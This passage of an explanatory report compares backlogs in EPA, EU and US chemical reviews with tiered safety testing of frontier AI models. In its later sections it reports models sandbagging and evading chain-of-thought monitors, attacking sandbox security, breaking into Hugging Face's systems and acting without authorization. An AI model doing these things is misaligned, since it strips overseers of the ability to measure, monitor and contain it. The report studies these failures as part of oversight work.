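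Adding up this cost across chemicals and years gives a weighted version of *A*, the total waiting time in the proof of Little's law. Little describes a general form of the law that allows such weights. Without weights, the 17 pesticides flagged for wildlife studies had waited a total of about 187 pesticide-years by July 2026.

The benefit of clearing the backlog is much harder to estimate in dollars. The Inspector General cited a 2016 study in *The Lancet* that put the annual cost of endocrine-disrupting pesticides in the United States at $42 billion. If clearing the backlog prevented 1 percent of that, it would save $420 million a year. Running the full Tier 1 battery on all 1,263 pesticides would cost about $1.1 billion at current prices, which the savings would cover in less than three years.

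But the 1 percent is only an illustration. Some of the $42 billion may come from pesticides whose dangers regulators already know about, and more screening would not reduce that part. Screening also prevents harm only if the EPA follows it with Tier 2 studies where necessary, and then with tighter limits.

The order of assessments also affects the total cost of delay, even if throughput stays the same. Suppose two pesticides each take a year to assess, and delay costs $10 million a year for one and $1 million a year for the other. The total is $12 million if the EPA starts with the first and $21 million if it starts with the second.

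The EPA has never ranked pesticides for screening by both *q* and *h*. It chose List 1 by exposure, which affects *h*, and Group 1 by activity in the automated models, which is a rough guide to *q*. It could combine exposure and activity using data it already has, since it estimates people's exposure to each pesticide during registration review.

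## How other chemical review programs handle the queue

Comparing the EPA's program with two other chemical reviews helps show which delays come from tiered testing and which come from the program's own rules. In the European Union, a pesticide's approval expires unless its maker applies for renewal, and since 2018 reviewers have had to decide each time whether the pesticide is an endocrine disruptor. In the US, a company can't sell a new industrial chemical until the EPA has judged its risks. Neither review uses a hormone screen followed by separately ordered confirmatory tests, but both had long backlogs in 2026.

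### One endocrine decision in the EU

The EU approves a pesticide's active ingredient for a fixed period, typically 10 to 15 years, according to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances*. The EU's endocrine criteria took effect on November 10, 2018, and apply to every approval and renewal, including applications already under review on that date.

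An ingredient meets the EU criteria if it harms a living animal or its offspring, acts on the hormone system, and causes the harm through that action. EU reviewers assess these conditions together, whereas the EPA splits them between its two tiers, so the EU doesn't have to decide whether a chemical should move to a second tier.

The EPA can keep a hormone-disrupting pesticide on the market by setting a safe exposure limit, but in the EU an ingredient that meets the criteria for endocrine disruptors loses its approval, with some exceptions. EU reviewers therefore don't need to find a safe dose, but manufacturers and growers have more reason to fight the finding.

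A renewal has four main steps:

1. The company submits its data to one member state, called the rapporteur.
2. The rapporteur writes a draft assessment.
3. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the other member states review the draft. EFSA has five months from the end of the comment period to reach a conclusion, or eight if the company has to supply more information, according to *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance flufenacet*.
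4. The European Commission proposes to renew or end the approval, and a committee of member states votes.

Sometimes the existing data are enough for an endocrine decision. According to *Updated peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance*, EFSA's April 2018 conclusion on the herbicide asulam did not settle whether it was an endocrine disruptor. The European Commission asked for a reassessment in February 2019. After an expert meeting that September, reviewers judged that asulam met the criteria for endocrine disruption in humans because of its thyroid effects.

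If the data are not enough, EFSA can stop the clock while the company runs new tests. For the fungicide boscalid, the pause lasted from August 2019 to January 2025. That is almost five and a half years, nearly three times as long as the two years the EPA gave companies for the whole Tier 1 battery. Boscalid's maker received another data request in October 2025, according to PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides. PAN Europe argues that EFSA could have reached a conclusion from the studies it already had.

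### What the EU has found

*Thresholds of adversity for endocrine disrupting substances* gives EFSA's tally from the summer of 2023:

| Result | Active ingredients |
|---|---|
| Endocrine disruptor | 9 |
| Not an endocrine disruptor | 28 |
| Assessment waived | 28 |
| More data needed | 31 |

EFSA had reached a verdict on 37 ingredients in a little under five years. That is about eight a year, slightly slower than the EPA's nine or so Tier 1 verdicts a year, counting from its first test orders. But EFSA's verdicts also covered harm, not just interaction with hormones. About a third of the 96 ingredients were still waiting for data.

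The EU also makes decisions about wildlife, which the EPA has postponed. EFSA concluded that the herbicide phenmedipham does not meet the criteria for endocrine disruption in humans but does meet them in animals other than mammals, because of thyroid effects. *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance phenmedipham* lists this as a critical area of concern.

A pesticide can stay on the market for some time after EFSA identifies it as an endocrine disruptor. PAN Europe's *Hormone disrupting pesticides (EDCs)* reports that the Commission first proposed a ban on endocrine grounds for the herbicide triflusulfuron-methyl, then proposed four more. But buprofezin, cyprodinil, fenoxaprop-P-ethyl and fludioxonil, which EFSA had also identified as endocrine disruptors, were still awaiting a decision in December 2025. Only buprofezin was on the agenda for that month's committee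 meeting, according to EDC-Free Europe's *Non renewal of four endocrine disrupting pesticides* (2025).

Some member states argued that banning both cyprodinil and fludioxonil could leave crops poorly protected, because the two work in similar ways. PAN Europe's *EU Member States obstruct ban on harmful Endocrine-Disrupting Pesticides* disputes this and says yields have held up after earlier bans. In both this delay and the one over the EPA's wildlife tests, scientists had finished their work but officials had not acted on it.

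### The renewal backlog and the 2026 proposals

The EU had about 200 renewal applications pending in May 2026, according to *Omnibus X* (2026), a letter from EFSA's executive director, Nikolaus Kriz, to the French legislator Benoît Biteau. About 80 had reached or passed EFSA's review. The other 120 were still with the rapporteurs, and Kriz wrote that the main cause of delay was the rapporteurs' lack of staff and money.

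He estimated that clearing the 200 applications would take about eight years with existing resources, or three years with 50 more staff and €15 million. That would raise the pace from 25 applications a year to about 67. The added cost per application would be €75,000 if the €15 million is a total, or €225,000 if it is annual. Either is well below the roughly $858,000 that a company would pay for the EPA's Tier 1 battery.

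Most of the files are with the rapporteurs, so the new EFSA staff would help little if they only reviewed finished drafts. Kriz proposed that they also help the rapporteurs write the drafts, but noted that the effect would depend on how much help member states asked for.

Meanwhile, the pesticides usually stay on sale. In the message Kriz was answering, Biteau wrote that a committee of member states "systematically" extends approvals due to expire during a review, although EU courts have ruled that such extensions must be exceptional.

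In December 2025 the Commission proposed ending routine renewals for most active ingredients. In its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), it argued that systematic renewals in food and feed regulation use significant resources without a matching gain in safety, and that authorities often miss legal deadlines. The health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, told the European Parliament that authorizing a product takes around ten years, according to Agence Europe's *Olivér Várhelyi wants to accelerate authorisation procedures for pesticides*.

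The member states chose a milder version on September 30, 2026. Their position would give unlimited approval only to low-risk ingredients, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). Most others would get 15 years at first and 25 years at each renewal. That would add five years to first approvals and ten to renewals, according to PAN Europe's *Open letter to the Irish Presidency of the EU Council* (2026).

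If the number of approved ingredients stays the same, renewing each one every 25 years instead of every 15 cuts yearly renewal applications by 40 percent. This would make future backlogs smaller but not clear the present one. Biteau noted that the Commission's proposal made no special provision for the 200 pending files, which would continue under the existing rules.

Longer approvals would also weaken the endocrine assessment, because reviewers apply the criteria only at approval or renewal. An ingredient last renewed before November 2018 could stay in use for many more years before anyone applied the criteria to it, unless regulators reopened its approval early. The Endocrine Society's *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Food and Feed Safety Omnibus Proposals* (2026), written with two European societies of hormone specialists, warned that the changes could prolong exposure to such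 pesticides.

Other critics want the EU to fix the shortage of reviewers instead. In September 2026, 573 researchers, doctors and other experts asked Parliament to pause its work until an independent assessment of the proposal was complete, according to Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026). They cited EFSA's statement that modest extra resources could speed up the reviews. But Kriz had told a parliamentary committee in April that he supported the proposal's objectives, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA Executive Director supports more targeted, risk-based approach to pesticides*, so he evidently saw the proposal and extra resources as compatible.

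The best evidence for keeping routine renewals is that, by PAN Europe's count, they have led to the removal of 54 active ingredients since 2011 because of risks to health or the environment. Regulators had not put 31 of these on their list of hazardous ingredients they hoped to replace. Some of those risks might have come to light anyway, but a review limited to the list would have missed more than half of the 54.

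Parliament will not vote on the package until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026).

### New industrial chemicals in the US

The EPA reviews new industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). A company must notify the agency before starting production and wait for a decision. The law gives the EPA 90 days, which it can extend by another 90.

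Since June 2016 the agency has had to make a formal finding on the risk of every such chemical. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows how it resolved the notices it completed up to April 1, 2025:

| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---|
| Company may sell the chemical without restrictions | 777 |
| Company may sell it with restrictions, in some cases while it develops more data | 1,001 |
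| Company may not sell it, or not until it supplies data | 23 |
| Company withdrew the notice | 466 |

The second row shows an option that the endocrine program lacks. If the EPA has too little information to judge a new chemical, it can allow sales under restrictions while the company produces the data, or block sales until the data arrive. It has rarely blocked sales, and a federal court overturned nine of the 23 orders in the third row.

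The EPA misses the 90-day limit in most cases. On January 23, 2026, 409 of the 446 notices under review had passed 90 days and 307 had passed a year, according to the American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade association. The *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports 571 pending submissions on June 1, down from 584 in January. Its totals are larger, probably because they include exemption applications, such as those for chemicals made in small quantities.

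The backlog grew because the EPA received 621 valid notices in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 but completed reviews of only 508. In 2024, it completed 216 and received 192, which reduced the backlog slightly. At that year's pace, the 427 notices under review in April 2025 would take about two years to complete.

Companies account for part of the wait. Of those 427 notices, 55 were waiting for the company to send more information and 81 for it to sign an order setting restrictions. Late information also creates extra work. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the EPA completed 258 risk assessments, of which 80 were "rework", which includes evaluating data that arrived after the first assessment. Similarly, Kriz thought that rejecting incomplete applications at the start could help prevent backlogs in the EU.

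### Comparing the three programs

The table covers the EPA's endocrine program as it applies to pesticides already on the market.

| | EPA endocrine program | EU pesticide renewal | US new chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act for the product to be on sale? | Nobody, until the EPA demands data | The company must apply for renewal, and officials extend the approval if the review runs late | The company must file a notice, and the EPA must make a decision |
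| Who pays? | Companies pay for tests, the EPA for most of its review | Companies supply the studies, while member states and EFSA provide reviewers | Companies pay fees and the cost of any tests |
| Does a deadline bind? | Congress set none for finishing, but the 2024 settlement set some targets | Reviewers have deadlines and approvals have expiry dates, but delays and extensions are common | The EPA usually misses the 90-day limit, but the company still can't sell |
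| What happens if data are missing? | The product stays on sale, and the EPA has to ask for the data | The clock stops, and the product usually stays on sale | The EPA can restrict or block sales until it has the data |

The backlogs in the second and third columns show that a program can fall far behind even if it doesn't use two tiers as the EPA does. A second tier adds a point where work can stop, and the 17 pesticides flagged for wildlife tests were stuck there for 11 years. But the EU has similar delays while companies run tests and while officials consider a ban, so merging the tiers would not necessarily have made the EPA's program fast.

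The supply of reviewers matters more than who pays for the tests, which explains little of the difference because companies bear much of that cost in all three programs. Fees can help pay for reviewers, but that income is not always secure. Beveridge & Diamond warned in June 2026 that the EPA's authority to collect TSCA fees would expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it.

Under the endocrine program's rules, a pesticide's maker does not have to submit data until the EPA asks for it, as with the 41 pesticides on List 2. An EU company in the same position would have had to apply for renewal or lose its approval, and endocrine disruption would have come up in the application without a special order.

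The 90-day limit has not made the EPA fast, but companies waiting to sell a product complain when a review is late, so deadlines alone do not explain the difference either. Bloomberg Law's *EPA, Industry Seek Ways to Speed Chemicals Reviews, Regulations* (2026) quotes Douglas Troutman, the EPA's head of chemical safety, calling it extremely important to get chemical reviews back on track. His office also runs the endocrine program, but the makers of older pesticides are not waiting to sell them and have no such reason to complain about delays.

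Comparing the endocrine program with two others can disprove simple explanations, such as the idea that only tiered programs develop backlogs or that a statutory deadline prevents them. It can't show how many years any single rule would have saved, because the programs differ in several ways at once. TSCA reviews cover every kind of hazard, not just hormonal effects. The EU divides its work among the member states. Both programs also have different budgets and legal powers from the endocrine program's.

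The 2016 change to TSCA is a better test of what happens when the law requires a decision, because the agency and the type of product stayed the same. Under the old rule, the queue stayed short largely because the EPA let companies sell most new chemicals without a formal risk finding. It made findings on only about 20 percent and dropped the rest from review. Requiring a finding on every chemical increased the workload about fivefold, by the EPA's estimate.

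Blocking sales until the review is complete would be harder for pesticides already in use, because farmers rely on them and a slow review could keep a safe product off the market. An expiry date like the EU's would suit these pesticides better. It makes the company apply for renewal and supply data, but it puts less pressure on reviewers if officials routinely extend it.

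## How AI developers and government institutes test models in tiers

AI developers also run quick tests on every major model and save slower ones for models that might be dangerous. The company releasing a model usually decides whether the model needs the slower tests. In 2026, two companies acted before such tests could give a conclusive answer. OpenAI tightened security around one model weeks before it confirmed how dangerous the model was, and Anthropic declared that it had crossed a threshold because of what it expected from future models.

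A model like the ones behind ChatGPT learns its abilities from data, so its developers cannot tell what it can do by reading its code and have to test it. In an automated test, a computer sets the model many tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and scores the results. The slower methods need people. In red-teaming, experts try to get the model to do something harmful. Researchers can also study whether a model helps people with dangerous laboratory work, or let an outside organization run its own tests.

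Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, while alignment tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it stays within its permissions. Developers also test whether their safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, stop people from misusing the model.

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a written safety policy for the most advanced, or "frontier", models. In such a policy, a company names the dangerous abilities it will test for and says what it will do if it finds them. The first company piloted one that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these policies have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

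### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
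| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by cutting the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024 |

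The policy dates from April 2025, but OpenAI still used its definition of Critical cyber capability in September 2026. It sets out the following steps:

1. Before release, every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations". These are automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders.
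3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can recommend a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.
4. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

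The policy covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as important AI agents that only its own staff use. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself. A major change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers set during training), can also require new tests. Smaller versions of a model that OpenAI has already judged to be below the High threshold usually need no further safety measures.

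OpenAI introduced this division because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It also planned periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests were accurate.

The group weighs a high score on an automated test alongside other evidence, such as how reliable the test is, before deciding whether to do a deep dive. It can also skip the deep dive and go straight to safeguards, which makes sense when the safeguards are ready and a false alarm would do little harm.

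### How a quick test can miss a danger

To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's policy is to find a testing method that overcomes this, or else assume the model is more capable than its score suggests.

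In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, without its monitors noticing. These monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them, so the result does not show that it sandbags without being pushed. But a low score from such a model is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an earlier one.

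### Who decides and whether release waits

OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for finishing a deep dive, so a release does not always have to wait for one. The policy does require safeguards before release for a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend whether to release a model. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it, and under the policy the group cannot "filibuster". Independent testing of a model's capabilities depends on whether OpenAI judges that the release warrants it and whether such testing is "available and feasible".

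The policy also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, show that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The provision is understandable because holding back a model prevents less harm once a similar one is available elsewhere, but it means that one company's weak testing can lower the standard at another.

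Anthropic's policy has changed more. Under the first version, from 2023, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still tied release to tests. Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold. If the model had passed the threshold, the company first needed stronger safeguards and a follow-up assessment.

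Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, issued on February 24, 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The version in effect since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has rules for writing, publishing and externally reviewing risk reports. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report since April 2026. It can also approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. This lets someone other than management start a closer examination. OpenAI's advisory group can also ask for one, but its members are company leaders appointed by management.

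Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes extra precautions. The company runs "early-warning" tests first. It then makes a broader assessment and decides whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). It applies some precautions before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added a second type of threshold, the "tracked capability level", in some areas.

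According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google DeepMind cannot release a model broadly until an internal body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the added thresholds but called the governance section "thin". It also criticized the company for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

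European Union law adds a trigger that does not depend on test results. The EU's AI Act, supplemented by a code of practice for general-purpose AI, decides which models face extra duties partly by how much computing power went into them. OpenAI addresses these duties in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. OpenAI's own policy has no computing-power cutoff. Computing power is easy to count, and developers know it early without having to interpret a test. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power.

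### Astra: safeguards before confirmation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve security after AI agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found that another model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's policy.

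| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold |
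| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, based on preliminary test results and expert assessments. Confirmation took another 25 days, during which the company treated Astra as if it were already at the Critical level, at least for security.

This is a reasonable way to handle a slow test. Suppose that *q* is the chance that the model is as dangerous as feared, *h* is the expected harm from a week without extra protection if it is that dangerous, and *c* is the weekly cost of the protection. Acting before confirmation is worthwhile if *q* × *h* is greater than *c*, so even a small *q* is enough when *h* is very large.

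OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the question. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

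The expert-led work was closer to the definition of Critical, because even a perfect score on known flaws could not have shown that the model finds new ones. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-defended operating system. The definition refers to "many" such systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether these results were enough.

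OpenAI's policy called for a halt until the company specified safeguards for a Critical model, and OpenAI described such safeguards before Astra's release. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold until they met the new security rules.

The weak point is that OpenAI set the standard late. In 2025 it expected to update its policy before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, when Astra was already under suspicion, it was still promising that update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the policy dated to 2023. So OpenAI was working out its requirements for a Critical model while preparing one for release, and then judged for itself that the model met them. If it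 had written the standard earlier, it would have had more difficulty fitting the requirements to what it could achieve by September.

OpenAI also limited the release at first, letting only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to widen access later. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government had made a similar request in June, when it wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. Limited access lets a company learn how people use a model before everyone has it.

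### GPT-6.1 Astra: a failure of behavior

On September 28, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

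The problem this time was the model's behavior. Persistence makes an agent more useful on long tasks, but it can also lead the agent to look for ways around restrictions. A test of capability alone might have counted the change as an improvement.

OpenAI had recently given alignment tests more weight. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. A model that passes first enters a period of restricted use. Another new test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, gives a model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

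A perfect result like this is encouraging, but OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that the absence of failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested. The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a good result for one version does not carry over to the next, so each version needs its own tests.

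The passing standard is less clear for behavior than for capability. The 2025 policy requires "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception and similar problems, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. In this case, its standard was strict enough to stop a release that customers would have paid for. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI has also proposed earlier checks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. The argument for earlier checks is strong, because a model that can break into other computers may do harm before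 anyone has decided whether to release it.

### Anthropic's threshold and the use of forecasts

In November 2026 Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

A forecast has an advantage here because observed evidence of faster research arrives late. One of the two criteria for OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is that progress runs at five times the 2024 pace for several months. By the time a company has measured that, it may already have produced several new generations of models, so OpenAI has a second, earlier criterion, which is an AI agent that does research better than any human.

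But outsiders can't check a forecast as they would a test score. Checking one requires knowing what the company assumed about future models and how quickly its research had been moving, and much of that is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's forecast led it to declare that it had met the threshold, but a company that wanted to avoid stricter rules could use an equally uncertain forecast to argue that it had not. It is therefore safer to use forecasts as a reason to add precautions than as a reason to delay testing.

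### A hard test that lasted months

Government institutes also build tests. The UK's AI Security Institute runs "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small company with weak defenses. The institute then built harder ranges.

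The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers followed good security practice and did not plant a way in. They spent five months on it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. On December 1 the institute published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

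| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The dates suggest that it was useful for testing the most advanced models only very briefly, if at all. If work on Zero Energy began soon after the April report, the range was ready around September, when OpenAI released a model that could solve it.

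The conditions favored the models. The institute switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack, and a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face its safeguards. But these conditions do not fully explain the result, because in every completed run the models found routes that the designers had not put there. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

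The result also supports OpenAI's decision to class both models as Critical. But the institute published it 89 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account until then.

A solved range can still show that a weaker model lacks an ability, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show which of two successful models is stronger. Even 12 successes in 12 runs leave some uncertainty about reliability, since a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about 5 percent of the time. Testers could compare how long each model takes or what each run costs, but they need a harder range to find the limits of the best models.

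### Time, money and people

The figures that OpenAI and the UK institute's tests have produced show where the work lies:

| Task | Time or cost |
|---|---|
| Building Zero Energy | 5 months |
| Running GPT-6.2 Astra on it once | $168 at the median; about $50 and 5 hours 18 minutes for the fastest run |
| Confirming that Astra was at the Critical level | 25 days after the first warning |
| Releasing Astra after confirmation | 2 days |
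| Monitoring models during training, tests and use | About 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored models use |
| Reacting to a serious alert | Up to 30 minutes to raise it, then 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the work |

Running an automated test is cheap. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. Most of the cost comes from the experts who design the test, so it matters how many models they can use it on. If a test costs *B* to build and *r* to run on one model, and remains useful for *n* models, the average cost per model is:

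*B*/*n* + *r*

Suppose five specialists spent five months building the range at $15,000 a month each, for a total of $375,000. If the range were used for ten models, testing would cost about $39,500 per model, including the runs. If it were useful for only one, testing that model would cost $377,000. Faster progress in AI therefore makes testing more expensive, even if the price of each run keeps falling.

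The five months may matter more than the money. A second team could start on the next range before models have solved the current one, but it would have to guess how capable models will be by the time the range is finished. The institute's experience with Zero Energy suggests that even specialists tend to underestimate this.

Monitoring is an ongoing cost. OpenAI requires it for training and tests in which its stronger models use tools, and for all of Astra's work with tools. If running a model costs $1 million, monitoring at the average rate adds about $200,000, and the bill grows with every new user. Monitoring may catch problems that tests before release missed, because it covers real use, which no test can fully imitate.

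Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to check alignment that do not depend on reading a model's reasoning.

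Testers are harder to add than computing power. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Either way, OpenAI's policy makes its leaders responsible for providing the staff and money to carry it out. These leaders also decide when to release a model, so they can face a shortage of testers and pressure to release at the same time.

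Outside testers have to cover several companies. As of December 2026, the UK institute had reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and it expected to test other developers' models later. Until it does, its hardest range has no public results for the best models from Anthropic or Google.

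## Which lessons from the program hold for AI assessment

The endocrine program's record suggests five lessons for testing AI models in tiers, though each needs adjusting. Testers should match their capacity for in-depth testing to the number of models the screen will probably flag, and decide beforehand what counts as a flag. Missed deadlines should have consequences, and outsiders should be able to see how many models are waiting. The fifth lesson is to skip the screen when enough evidence already exists. It transfers least well because a new version of a model can behave differently from the last one.

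### Published comparisons with drugs and chemicals

Most writers who compare AI testing with other fields look to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined FDA-style oversight for the general-purpose models that companies build products on. In October 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also called for such an approval system, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

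Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for the FDA's method, in which the regulator requires a company to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The two powers reinforce each other, because companies pay for large trials when they can't sell a drug without them. The endocrine program has only the first power over pesticides already on sale. The EPA can demand tests, but sales can continue whatever the results unless the agency acts.

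Carpenter and Ezell doubted that requiring approval would suit the most advanced AI models of 2024. Drug regulators deal with a well-defined product, known companies and familiar risks. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how likely it is, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what a new AI model might do. Carpenter and Ezell thought these conditions could develop later and did not rule out approval.

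The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that the FDA approach fits finished applications better than the underlying models, because testers can more easily check whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use. In Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, experts from eight fields found that strict testing before release gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. They also warned that early design choices are hard to undo, as in the endocrine program, where the EPA adopted its tiers in 1998 and did not change their order until 2023.

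Comparisons with chemicals are rarer. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020) is a short thought experiment about applying the registration rules for chemicals and pesticides to AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of models that companies use internally before release, goes further and proposes limits on who may use an unreleased model and for what. These limits resemble US rules for testing new chemicals and pesticides. A company that wants to try out a new chemical on a limited market must persuade the EPA that doing so poses no unreasonable risk, and must state the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people who will receive it. Tests of a new pesticide need a permit too.

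That is a good argument for controlling access early, but those EPA rules apply before a product is on the market, so they offer little guidance on clearing a backlog of products already in use. The five lessons are therefore inferences from the endocrine program's record, although published work supports parts of several of them.

### Where the comparison is weak

Pesticides can stay in use for decades, but an AI model may have a successor within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. When developers withdraw models that nobody has assessed, those models leave the queue, so an AI backlog may shrink instead of growing. The delay can still do harm, because people used the model in the meantime and its successor can probably do the same things. If the developer has published the weights, people can keep using their copies for years.

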